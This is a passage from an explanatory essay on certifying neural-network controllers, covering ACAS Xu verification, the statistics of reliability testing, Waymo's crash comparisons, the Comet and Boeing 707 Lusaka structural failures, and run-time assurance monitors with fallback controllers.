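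A property about one answer also does not cover a whole encounter, because each turn changes the next set of inputs. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) examined the networks in this closed loop and found them unsafe. In part of one encounter, the networks advise a weak right turn for nine seconds while the distance shrinks from about 4,200 feet to 2,500, and they change to a strong turn only at 2,300 feet.

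Engineers have an alternative to a network for this problem. Each table has about 90 million states, few enough for a computer to check them all. Boniol and colleagues compressed each table from 944 megabytes to less than 3 without changing any advisory, and checked the result against every entry. Their version handles only one intruder at a time because it drops the scores needed to weigh several. Engineers may not need a learned controller when they can list every case, but they want one most for jobs such as interpreting camera images, where no such table could exist.

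Driving is one of those jobs. On 11 December 2023, a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards at an angle across two lanes. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. No one was hurt. When Waymo recalled the software in February 2024, it explained that the cars had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move because its orientation did not match its direction of travel. A requirement to avoid other vehicles would have covered the case in principle. The developers could describe the specific failure clearly once it had happened, but probably no one had thought beforehand to specify a pickup being towed backwards at an angle.

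### Aircraft had unlisted failures too

Aircraft makers did not foresee everything either, including how airline crews would cope with ground stalls and Dutch rolls. Conventional software can also contain unlisted mistakes, and DO-178C does not assign them a probability. A regulator who demanded a complete list of failures from a learned controller's developers would be asking for something no aircraft maker has ever supplied.

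This objection is sound, so approval cannot require a complete list of failures. But failures still differ in what engineers can learn from them. Engineers traced the Comet crashes at Rome and Karachi to a physical cause they could measure, so they learned about a whole range of weights, speeds and runways from two accidents.

When a verifier or an accident reveals a fault in a network, developers learn about one input and perhaps a small region around it. They can add similar examples to the training data, but retraining may change every weight, including those that produced correct answers. With ACAS Xu, they could rerun all 186 checks in an afternoon. For a controller that works from camera images, they have no such set of proofs, and they can't tell how many failure conditions should share the allowance of one accident in 10 million hours. They need ways to support a safety claim without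 listing every failure, such as statistical tests of how often the whole system fails, or a simpler monitor that takes over near a safety limit.

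## How much testing would show that a controller is safe

Engineers can test a system statistically without listing the ways it might fail. They run the whole system in realistic conditions, count the failures, and work out what failure rate the count supports. The method is the same for a neural network as for a hydraulic pump, but demonstrating a very low failure rate takes an enormous amount of running time.

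### What a clean record proves

Suppose a controller fails at a constant but unknown rate of λ times per hour, and nothing that happens in one hour affects another. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). If λ is high, a clean record would take remarkable luck. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would need luck of less than 1 in 20, so the highest rate still in contention satisfies:

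e^(−λn) = 0.05

λ = ln 20 ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 3,000 hours without a failure, an engineer can claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 hours, the 95 percent upper bound, because a controller with a higher rate would have failed by then at least 95 percent of the time.

Showing that a system meets aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure condition, one in a billion per hour, therefore takes 3 billion failure-free hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need 1,000 years to accumulate them. A single failure during testing would raise the bound to about 4.7 ÷ n, and the time needed to nearly 1,600 years.

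Even these figures assume that the hours are independent and resemble future service. Hours driven by copies of one network may not be independent. In Phoenix, two Waymo cars running the same software hit the same odd object, a towed pickup, within minutes of each other. A thousand cars driving around one city on one dry day provide less evidence than the same number of independent, representative hours would.

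### Why more testing does not solve the problem

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli at NASA, considers a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for a failure to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought that budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

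Reaching the target can take too long even if developers fix each fault they find and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli made such an extrapolation with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but the last of those faults would appear so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

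Testing faster than real time helps only some systems. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so faster testing would save little time. A system that receives one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing if each input took a tenth of a second to test. An emergency shutdown system might receive inputs almost that rarely, but a controller that flies or drives continuously receives them far more often.

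*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief and updates it with evidence. An observer with no prior opinion who sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it even odds of running another 1,000 hours without failing. To give it even odds of running a billion more hours, the observer would first have to see it run for a billion hours without failing.

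They also found diminishing returns in the test records of a command-and-control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The frequent faults had shown up early, leaving the rare ones. A fix can also introduce a fault worse than the one it removes, so testers have to rebuild confidence after each change.

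### From test drives to a driverless fleet

Statistical testing is more practical for cars, because human drivers crash often enough that a test fleet can drive the miles needed for a comparison. In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock started from the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. They divided 3 by that rate and found that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

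Paddock told GlobalSpec, a trade publication, that no developer had then logged more than about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving could not provide enough evidence before the public began using the cars.

Ten years later, a fleet has driven almost that distance, but as a commercial service. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of all human-driven passenger vehicles on the same kinds of road in those areas, excluding freeways. It also gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most.

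The counts below follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals come from the standard formula for rare events, with the human rate taken as exact.

| Outcome | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction, with 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82 percent (79 to 85) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82 percent (77 to 85) |
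| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95 percent (85 to 99) |
| Death | about 3 deaths, at the 2013 national rate | not reported separately | unresolved |

The first three results are far too large to be luck, but the same cannot yet be shown for deaths. With about three deaths expected, even zero would fall just short of passing the 1-in-20 test, and one would fall much further short. Waymo includes deaths in the serious-injury category and does not analyse them separately, because it does not yet have enough miles.

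Small numbers also affect the results for individual cities. Waymo's table shows a 100 percent reduction in serious-injury crashes for both Los Angeles and Atlanta. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten such crashes over the same distance, so having none is strong evidence. In Atlanta they would have had about two, and a fleet no better than human drivers would have a 15 percent chance of having none.

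The intervals account for chance but not for an unfair comparison with human drivers. Police never hear about many minor crashes between human drivers, so Waymo assumes that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported and raises the human figure accordingly. Without that adjustment the reduction would still be about 74 percent. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which found that its cars had 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90 percent fewer than recent models. Nobody has a comparable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive. The results also do not cover driving in snow, which is rare in all five areas.

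So the fleet has very probably reduced injuries where it operates, which is impressive, but road safety is a much easier target than aviation safety. At an average of 20 miles per hour, Waymo's total comes to about 14 million hours. Even if the cars had driven all of them without a crash, the upper bound on their crash rate would still be more than 200 times aviation's target of one in a billion per hour.

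### What evidence from before the test can add

The 3 ÷ n rule leaves out what engineers knew before testing began. Developers normally have evidence from design reviews, simulations and safety features, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives a cautious way to include it. An assessor only has to state a limited belief, such as 90 percent confidence that a car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. The method then uses the least favourable probability distribution consistent with that belief. In this example, it assigns the remaining 10 percent to the possibility that the car is only just worse than human drivers, since a car that is worse by a small margin is the hardest to expose in testing.

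Going from 90 to 95 percent confidence means raising the odds that the car is safe from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1. The clean record must therefore be about twice as likely for a safe car as for an unsafe one:

e^(−pn) = 9 ÷ 19 = 0.47

With p at the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, n is about 69 million miles for an assessor who starts with 90 percent confidence, a quarter of the RAND figure. An assessor who starts with 10 percent confidence needs 476 million. But a car no safer than a human driver has a 47 percent chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, so most of the first assessor's final confidence comes from the initial 90 percent, which may itself be a guess.

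The records also have to distinguish between kinds of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether to override a car's planned movement. The monitor can fail by stepping in needlessly or by not stepping in when it should. If the log records only that it failed, an assessor who tries to be cautious in assuming which kind of failure it was can still be dangerously optimistic. Even a detailed log leaves some cases uncertain. When the monitor brakes and nobody is hurt, analysts have to simulate what would have happened if it hadn't braked.

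Simulation can supply far more miles than any road fleet. By 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven 20 million on the road. Simulated miles are useful evidence only if the simulator reproduces the conditions that cause failures. Waymo reconstructed fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is good evidence about human mistakes, but human crash records are a poor guide to mistakes that only software makes. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. Doubt remains about whether the test equipment works properly and can recognise a wrong answer. An assessor who sees a 2 percent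 chance that the simulator omits an important hazard cannot remove that doubt by running the simulator for longer.

A developer can also argue from similarity to a proven system, on the assumption that the new product belongs to the same population as the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini showed that, for an observer with no other information, the chance of another success after n successes in n attempts is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). If a company's ten previous products were all safe, the chance that its next one is safe would be 11 in 12, which is far too low for aviation. They thought even this estimate was optimistic, because engineers had no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are.

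### Why airliners became reliable anyway

Modern airliners crash so rarely that someone must have solved this problem or got round it. The sociologist John Downer (2024), in *Rational Accidents*, argues that tests and calculations were not enough on their own. Every test simplifies reality. For example, certification engineers fire dead birds into a running engine, but they have to choose how many, how large and how fast, and a real flock may differ in a way they thought unimportant. Some errors therefore survive even rigorous assessment.

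Downer argues that airliners became reliable because manufacturers changed their designs slowly, airlines flew them for a very long time, and investigators studied the accidents. Each new model kept most of the design features proven in earlier ones. Downer doubts that applying aviation's methods to other dangerous technologies, such as nuclear reactors, would make them as reliable, because they lack this history.

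The 3 ÷ n rule supports much of this, but it also implies that long service can show only that the aircraft as a whole is safe, not that each failure condition meets its own limit. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft could fly 30 million hours in ten years, and if the aircraft's systems caused no accidents in that time, that would be enough to confirm the overall goal of one in 10 million per hour. But if a particular failure never occurred in the 90 million hours that the fleet flies in 30 years, the rule would still show only that its rate is below about one in 30 million per hour.

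Littlewood and Strigini had considered the same explanation in 1993 and accepted only part of it. Small changes, each followed by long service, can justify great confidence if the parts interact in simple ways. But strengthening one part of a structure can move the strain to another part that was not built for it. They also noted that engineers can learn more from a test than its hours alone suggest if they load the structure beyond anything it will meet in service. This works because more stress reliably makes a structure more likely to fail, but the same is often not true of software.

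Engineers who build and assess critical software disagree about what to do instead. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reported that some practitioners had used their work to defend the existing software standard, on the grounds that a regulator should not demand a number nobody can demonstrate. Others rejected probabilities for design faults altogether and wanted better engineering practices. Littlewood and Strigini replied that choosing between sets of practices still requires an estimate of which leads to fewer accidents. Ashmore, of Britain's defence laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case but probably not in all, and that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Ashmore's position seems the most useful, because the right answer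 depends on the target. Waymo can measure its injury rate, but a rate of one failure in a billion hours is too low for anyone to measure.

### Counting the hours for the 707

By one account, the 707 and its prototype flew about 1,650 hours of tests before certification. If those had been random hours of airline service with no failures, they would have shown a failure rate below one per 550 hours. That bound would still allow each aircraft five crashes a year.

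The regulator had better grounds for confidence than this, because pilots spent the test hours on demanding manoeuvres and engineers could use the results to calculate how the aircraft would behave in milder cases. In Downer's terms, though, the 707 was a large step from earlier designs. The main civil precedent was the Comet, which had a poor safety record. Boeing's most relevant experience came from military jets: the B-47 bomber, which also had swept wings and engines hung below them, and the tanker developed from the same prototype as the 707.

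The military flying hours were weaker evidence about hazards that depended on airline crews, as the losses of control in 1959 showed. Those accidents and the heavier losses of 1962 fit Downer's view that a new kind of aircraft becomes reliable only through experience in service, though growing traffic accounts for part of the increase in losses. Later designs could build on experience with the 707. Boeing kept its fuselage width for the 727 and 737 and applied much of what it had learned.

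### When the network changes every month

A developer who retrains a driving network every four weeks has much less time to learn from service. Waymo's fleet was driving over 4 million miles a week when it published its figures through December 2025. At that pace, each version would cover about 16 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 60 injury crashes and Waymo's cars about 11, so the developer could tell fairly quickly whether a new version was much worse. Human drivers would have only three or four serious-injury crashes, so a version with none would barely pass the test. Matching the RAND figure for deaths would take 69 weeks with no deaths and no retraining.

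Waymo avoids this problem by pooling the miles from all its software versions, which is a reasonable way to measure the effect of the whole service. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier comparison over 7.1 million miles that found an 80 percent reduction in injury crashes, close to the 82 percent at 271 million. This consistency suggests that Waymo's development process works. It is weaker evidence that the next version will be safe, because one bad release would hardly change an average over so many miles.

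*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the stricter view that data from earlier versions of machine-learning software probably cannot support a reliability claim for a new one, because developers cannot explain what changed inside it. Zhao and colleagues offer a compromise in which miles driven by earlier versions count for more when the assessor is more confident that the new version is no worse. They start with a car that has driven the 69 million miles from their earlier example.

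| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | none | none |
| 99 percent | 19 million | about 5 weeks |
| 80 percent | 170 million | about 10 months |

Even with 99 percent confidence that each new version is no worse than the last, a developer on a four-week schedule would replace each version before finishing its test. With 80 percent confidence, the new version needs more test miles than the old one did from scratch. This is because the old version began with 90 percent confidence that it was extremely safe, while the new one begins with only a weaker claim.

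Developers could avoid some of this by relying on a part that does not change. Zhao and colleagues suggest a simple safety subsystem, built without machine learning, that stops the car. Engineers could verify it by conventional methods and keep it when they retrain the network, though they would still have to check that it catches any new mistakes the retrained network makes.

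## Fail-safe structures and run-time monitors

In the 1950s, aircraft designers adopted the idea that a design can survive a failure whose cause nobody foresaw, as long as something contains the effect. Boeing applied this principle to the 707's structure after metal fatigue had destroyed two Comets. Engineers now apply it to learned controllers as run-time assurance, in which a simpler, verified monitor takes over when a complex controller approaches a safety limit. A simple subsystem that can stop a car, whatever its neural network outputs, uses the same idea. Either kind of back-up works only under certain conditions, and six people died in 1977 in a 707 whose back-up did not meet them.

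### The Comets lost to fatigue

On 10 January 1954 a BOAC Comet left Rome for London. About twenty minutes later, as it climbed through 27,000 feet near Elba, a radio message from the crew broke off mid-sentence and the aircraft fell into the sea, killing all 35 people aboard. Nothing linked the accident to the ground stalls at Rome and Karachi.

BOAC suspended its Comet services while a committee looked for causes. The committee thought fire was the most likely. It also considered fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated loads, but mainly in the wing. De Havilland had put part of a cabin through 18,000 pressure cycles, and its engineers believed this removed any doubt about the cabin, according to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955). After many modifications, the Comets returned to service on 23 March.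 On 8 April another broke up near Naples, killing 21 people, and the government withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness.

Ten days later Arnold Hall, director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, decided to test a complete cabin. An airliner's cabin holds air at a higher pressure than the air outside, so every flight stretches the skin once. Farnborough's engineers put a Comet that had served with BOAC into a tank, filled the tank and the cabin with water, and pumped more water into the cabin to imitate each flight. They also flexed the wings as gusts would. They used water because it hardly compresses, so a rupture does little damage. Compressed air would have burst the cabin with the force of a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence.

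| Cabin | Pressure cycles before failure |
|---|---|
| De Havilland's test section, 1953 | 18,000 |
| Farnborough's Comet | about 3,060 (1,230 in flight, 1,830 in the tank) |
| Comet lost near Elba | 1,290 |
| Comet lost near Naples | 900 |

De Havilland had designed the cabin to last about 10,000 flights. The cabin tested at Farnborough split at the corner of a window, where the stress at normal cabin pressure was probably over 40,000 pounds per square inch. De Havilland had calculated 28,000, but that was an average over two or three inches of skin. Then an Italian fishing boat brought up a piece of the Elba aircraft's cabin roof, which showed signs of fatigue beside the corner of a small window over an aerial.

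The Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, W. Tye, was not entirely convinced that fatigue was the cause, because two aircraft were unlikely to fail at around 1,000 flights if 3,000 was a fair average life. Farnborough replied that the lives of nominally identical structures under high stress vary by at least nine to one, and the lives of these three cabins varied by only a little over three to one. Tye had no other cause to suggest, and the court accepted fatigue. The piece of roof makes that conclusion strong for the Elba accident, but for Naples it depends mostly on the similarity of the two accidents, because little of the second aircraft was recovered from 3,300 feet of water.

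### Why the earlier test misled

De Havilland had done more testing than the rules required. British requirements called for a test at one and a third times the working pressure, and the company tested to twice the working pressure. It applied between one and two times the working pressure about 30 times, then ran 2,000 cycles at slightly above working pressure. In 1953, when regulators began to worry about fatigue in cabins, the company pressurised the same test section another 16,000 times.

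The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* explains why the section lasted so long. A simple calculation puts the stress at the window corners, at twice the working pressure, at about 86,000 pounds per square inch, well above the metal's breaking strength of about 65,000. The metal did not break, because it stretched permanently at the corners and passed some of the load to the metal around it. This cold-working made the corners more resistant to fatigue and left them in compression when the pressure was released, which tends to hold cracks closed. No Comet in service had gone through such a test, so de Havilland had measured the fatigue life of a cabin that was more resistant to fatigue than the others at the corners, where they would crack.

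The overload may not be the whole explanation. The test section was only the front part of a cabin, and a stiff bulkhead closed its open end near the windows. The inquiry could not tell whether this made the section stronger or weaker. In July 1956 a revised British rule dealt with both problems by requiring manufacturers to test fatigue on a complete cabin not already used for strength tests.

Each of de Havilland's tests was sensible by itself, but the company treated the specimen as a typical Comet after its history had made it unusual. Developers of learned controllers can make the same mistake if they test a network at full numerical precision and install a compressed version, or test it on simulated images and connect it to a real camera. The closest parallel is a developer who keeps adjusting a network until it passes a fixed set of test cases. The adjustments improve the network's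 performance on those cases, much as earlier tests had strengthened the specimen's window corners, and its score is no longer good evidence of how it will handle new ones. Installing an exact copy in every aircraft does not solve the problem, because the approved network is itself the one that was fitted to the test cases.

### The fail-safe rule and how the 707 met it

Before 1956, American rules dealt with fatigue through the safe-life approach, in which a manufacturer either kept stresses too low for cracks to start or retired the part before its fatigue life ran out. After the Comet accidents, regulators added a fail-safe option (FAA, *Fuselage Structural Integrity Forum*, 2011). A manufacturer using it had to show, by analysis, tests or both, that a catastrophe was not probable after the failure of "a single principal structural element". The damaged structure had to carry 92 percent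 of the highest load expected in service, which was 80 percent multiplied by 1.15 to allow for the jolt when the element broke.

Boeing chose this option for the 707. It had applied for its certificate in 1955, before the option existed, so the later amendments in the letter of October 1957 presumably added the rule to the 707's certification basis.

A fail-safe rule has the advantage of applying whatever the cause of a failure. An engineer assumes that a part has broken, whether from fatigue, corrosion or a flying piece of engine, and works out what happens next. *Threats to Aircraft Structural Safety* (Tiffany, Gallagher and Babish, 2010) reports about 500 cases in American commercial aviation between 1963 and 1989 in which fragments of a broken engine escaped its casing. Few of these destroyed the aircraft, and the paper credits fail-safe structures. Some of the fragments must have missed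 anything important, but the number of survivals is still impressive.

To develop the 707's cabin, Boeing dropped guillotine blades through pressurised fuselage sections in about 30 tests, changing the design until the structure stopped the resulting cracks. Straps and frames attached to the skin can stop a crack by taking up the load as it reaches them. The Comet had no such features. The longest crack the 707 sections stopped was 43.6 inches. In 1970 a frame broke on an Aer Lingus 707 in service, and the structure stopped a 40-inch crack in the skin much as it had in the tests.

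Manufacturers liked the fail-safe option because it required no full-scale fatigue test and set no limit on an aircraft's life. Some engineers had doubts early on. In the early 1970s Britain's Civil Aviation Authority capped the 707 at 60,000 flying hours, but the next failure came at 47,621 hours.

### Lusaka

On 14 May 1977 a Dan-Air 707-321C carrying cargo from London was approaching Lusaka, Zambia, in good weather. About 25 seconds after the crew selected landing flap, the right half of the tailplane came off. An airliner's tailplane pushes down to keep the nose up, so the nose dropped and the aircraft dived into the ground from about 800 feet. All six people aboard died.

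In *Aircraft Accident Report No. 9/78*, the British investigator Wilkinson (1979) traced the failure to the rear spar, a beam running the length of the tailplane. According to the FAA's *Boeing 707-300*, this spar normally carried about 95 percent of the load. Its strength came mainly from its chords, the thick metal members along its top and bottom edges. On the original 707-100, the front spar could take over if the top chord broke. Boeing had proved this by fitting a special pin that snapped under full load.

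The 707-300 had a larger tailplane, so Boeing added a third chord halfway up the rear spar as a back-up. It placed the new chord where bending produced almost no stress and gave it a loose-fitting pin, so that it would carry no load and suffer no fatigue until something else broke. Then flight tests showed that the tailplane twisted too easily, so Boeing replaced part of its aluminium top skin with stainless steel. The stiffer skin took more of the load and passed it through the fasteners into the top chord.

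A crack started at the eleventh fastener hole, about 14 inches from the pin that held the tailplane on. It grew for about 7,200 flights before it cut through the chord. Boeing had not tested the new tailplane for fatigue, and neither American nor British rules required it to.

The middle chord, which was the back-up, failed because the upper chord broke in a place Boeing hadn't planned for. Boeing had planned for a break at the upper chord's inner end, where it joined the fuselage. The crack cut the chord farther out, leaving a short, stiff stub attached. Boeing had assumed that the stub would carry no load and that the load would run along the middle chord into the fuselage, but about 30 percent of the bending load went back up into the stub. This pulled on the edge of the middle chord across the grain of the metal, where it was weaker. The edge tore away, and the tear turned down through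 the chord.

Boeing's rig tests after the accident showed that the back-up structure worked for the failure it had anticipated but not for the one that had occurred about a foot away. With the top pin removed, which was close to the case Boeing had analysed for certification, the tailplane took two-thirds of a design gust load without damage. With the top chord cut where the Dan-Air crack had been, the spar eventually broke at a load only about 35 percent above that of a normal approach, which a pilot could have exceeded by pulling the nose up.

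An inspector could still have saved the aircraft after the top chord broke, because it probably made up to 100 more flights. A complete break would probably have been visible, but a partial crack was practically undetectable by eye, even with dye. Boeing recommended a visual check every 1,800 hours, or about 480 flights at this aircraft's average of 3.8 hours per flight with Dan-Air, so a period of 100 flights had at best about a one in five chance of including a check. Dan-Air's last check came 176 landings before the crash, when the chord was probably still in one piece.

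Maintenance offered other chances to find the problem. Boeing also recommended a more thorough internal inspection, but only for a quarter of the fleet every 21,000 hours, and inspectors had poor access to the front of the spar. Someone had already replaced several fasteners near the crack with weaker ones, probably because the originals had loosened or bent, but investigators found no record of the reason. When airlines inspected the 521 aircraft with this tailplane, they found cracks in 38.

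### From fail-safe to damage tolerance

Wilkinson concluded that a structure with one spare load path is fail-safe only until the main path breaks. After that it depends on the spare, which also has a limited life, so inspectors have to find the first failure before the second occurs. Boeing had provided the spare chord but had not made sure that anyone would notice when it came into use.

The FAA ordered the first inspections four days after the crash, and in 1979 it ordered operators to add a fourth chord. From December 1978 it also required manufacturers to show damage tolerance in new designs. FAA guidance defines damage tolerance as a structure's ability to keep its required strength for a period of use after a given level of damage. The manufacturer estimates how long a crack takes to grow from the smallest size inspectors can find to the largest the structure can bear, then schedules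 inspections within that time. Manufacturers could still use the safe-life approach where inspection was impractical.

The Lusaka crack took about 3,500 flights to cross the exposed top of the chord. After the accident, new directives required repeat inspections every 375 flights, which would have given inspectors about nine chances to find the crack in that time. The directives also introduced electrical methods that can find partial cracks. If each inspection had a 50% chance of missing the crack, independent of the others, all nine would miss it in about one case in 500.

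The Lusaka accident was one of several reasons for the new rule. The industry was already discussing alternatives to fail-safe design, and a Hawker Siddeley 748 had lost a wing in 1976. But the 707 was a clear case of an aircraft that met the fail-safe rule on paper without being fail-safe.

Inspections work less well once a whole structure is old, because cracks then start in many places at once. Tiffany and colleagues describe tests in which cracks of only 0.02 to 0.04 inches, in the fastener holes ahead of a larger crack, cut a panel's remaining strength by 20 to 30 percent. In 1988 an Aloha Airlines 737 lost a large part of its cabin roof this way. The parts that should have stopped the main crack had aged along with the part that failed. FAA (1998) tightened the rule to make manufacturers prevent such widespread cracking throughout an aircraft's planned service life.

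### How run-time assurance works

Run-time assurance applies the fail-safe idea to control. Engineers assume that the learned controller will sometimes give a bad command, and they design the rest of the system to survive it. Each cycle, perhaps many times a second, goes as follows:

1. The learned controller reads the sensors and proposes a command, such as lowering the nose.
2. The monitor takes the aircraft's measured height, speed and rate of descent and predicts what would happen if the fallback had to take over.
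3. If the prediction stays clear of the safety limit, a switch passes on the learned controller's command. If not, the switch connects the fallback.
4. The fallback makes a simple recovery, such as levelling the wings and climbing. It keeps control until the aircraft is well clear of the limit, so that the two controllers do not trade places several times a second.

Programmers write the monitor, the switch and the fallback line by line, so they can trace and test the code under the ordinary software standard or prove properties of it mathematically. The fallback does not have to do the job well. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Lui Sha, 2001) makes this argument and gives the Boeing 777 as an example. The 777's normal flight-control software was new, but the aircraft also carried a simpler controller based on the control laws of the older 747.

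Such a division can greatly reduce testing. Suppose a learned controller heads for a safety limit once in 1,000 hours and the back-up fails once in 10,000 takeovers. If the two are independent, the aircraft crosses the limit once in 10 million hours. Demonstrating that rate directly, at the usual 95 percent confidence, would take 30 million hours without a failure. Demonstrating the back-up's failure rate takes 30,000 successful takeovers, which engineers can stage, mostly in simulation. But the staged takeovers have to resemble the real ones. Boeing's test with the special pin also staged a takeover, but it used an earlier tailplane and a different break.

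### The height at which the monitor must act

The switch must occur while the fallback can still recover the aircraft. Checking that the aircraft is above its minimum height is not enough, because an aircraft above that height can already be certain to drop below it.

Suppose an unmanned aircraft must stay above 500 feet. The sensors, monitor and control surfaces together take one second to respond, and the fallback can then slow the descent at half the acceleration due to gravity, or 16 feet per second every second. For a descent rate of w feet per second:

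height lost = w × 1 + w² ÷ (2 × 16)

| Descent rate (feet per second) | Lost during the delay | Lost in the pull-up | Lowest safe height for the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 feet | 78 feet | 628 feet |
| 100 | 100 feet | 313 feet | 913 feet |
| 200 | 200 feet | 1,250 feet | 1,950 feet |

The pull-up distance grows with the square of the descent rate, so no single switching height suits every descent. A monitor that always switched at 1,000 feet would be adequate for a descent at 100 feet per second, but at 200 feet per second the aircraft would hit the ground still descending at 120 feet per second, even though the monitor and the fallback had both worked as designed.

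The table also assumes that the descent stays steady during the delay. The learned controller is still in command during that second and could push the nose down further. If it can steepen the descent by at most 16 feet per second, an aircraft descending at 100 feet per second loses 108 feet during the delay and then needs 421 feet to pull up from 116 feet per second. The switching height rises from 913 feet to about 1,029. A real monitor would add more for altimeter errors and sinking air.

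For this calculation, engineers need to know the worst thing the learned controller could do in one second, not every way it could fail. The strength of the control surfaces limits how much it can do in that time. A test crew can measure the remaining quantities, just as one could measure the 707's take-off speeds.

### Monitors in standards and in flight

ASTM International standardized this arrangement for unmanned aircraft in 2017, as F3269, and broadened the standard to aircraft in general in 2021. The standard separates the complex function from the safeguards around it: a component that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. Developers can then concentrate their most rigorous evidence on the safeguards, though how much credit they get for this depends on the regulator.

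The best-known working example is the automatic ground-collision avoidance system that the US Air Force began fitting to its F-16 fighters in 2014, which monitors a human pilot. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take in an automatic recovery and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When that path is about to come within a set margin of the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and the system pulled the aircraft out of its dive. It would have done the same if the pilot had been disoriented or looking at the wrong instrument, because it does not depend on the reason for the dive.

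Some recent tests of learned controllers have used a human back-up instead. Between 28 May and 3 June 2025, Saab and the German company Helsing flew a Gripen E fighter three times with Helsing's AI agent, Centaur, manoeuvring it in simulated long-range combat. On the last flight the opponent was a real Gripen D. A safety pilot in the cockpit could take back control. This is a reasonable way to begin, but it is weak evidence that an automatic monitor would work, because a trained pilot can recognise dangers that nobody has defined mathematically. This kind of back-up also cannot protect an aircraft that has no pilot aboard.

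### Where a monitor fails

A height floor suits a monitor because engineers can measure how close the aircraft is to it, but many important limits have no such measure. A car's monitor can calculate its stopping distance, but it has no formula for whether a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb. No sensor can measure how harmful a general-purpose model's medical advice is. Developers can train a second network to judge the advice, but that monitor is also a learned system whose failures nobody can list. Dan-Air's inspectors similarly could recognise a broken chord but had no practical way to see how close an unbroken one was to breaking.

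Even a monitor that acts in time needs a safe fallback to switch to. A car can usually stop, but stopping on a railway crossing is more dangerous than driving on. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. It stopped, then began its standard manoeuvre of pulling over, and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but like the 707's middle chord, the manoeuvre failed in a case that its designers had not analysed. A fallback is also rarely used, as the chord was, so operators have to test it regularly. They also have to investigate every real takeover as a fault, even if the recovery succeeds, because otherwise they are relying on the fallback without having checked the main system.

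A monitor that uses the same learned vision system as the controller will miss any object that the vision system misses. When the two Waymo cars in Phoenix misjudged the path of a towed pickup, a monitor that relied on the same predicted path would have found nothing wrong. Separate sensors, such as a radar that measures distance directly, reduce this risk but can share others, such as heavy rain. Engineers who count back-ups can easily overlook the connections between them. On the 707, the two chords were separate pieces of metal, but when one broke, the plate between them carried load from it into the spare in a way that tore the spare.

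False alarms limit how cautious a monitor can be. Each allowance in the altitude example raises the switching height, so the monitor takes over in more cases where the learned controller could have flown safely. If real danger arises once in 10,000 hours and the monitor steps in needlessly once in 100 hours, then 100 of every 101 takeovers are needless, and operators will want to switch it off. The designers of the F-16 system therefore ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and staying out of the pilot's way. Before the Lusaka crash, the warning was that fasteners were loosening and bending across the fleet. Mechanics saw loose fasteners all the time and most were harmless, so they replaced them and did not tell Boeing.

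## Approval rules for learned systems in aircraft and cars

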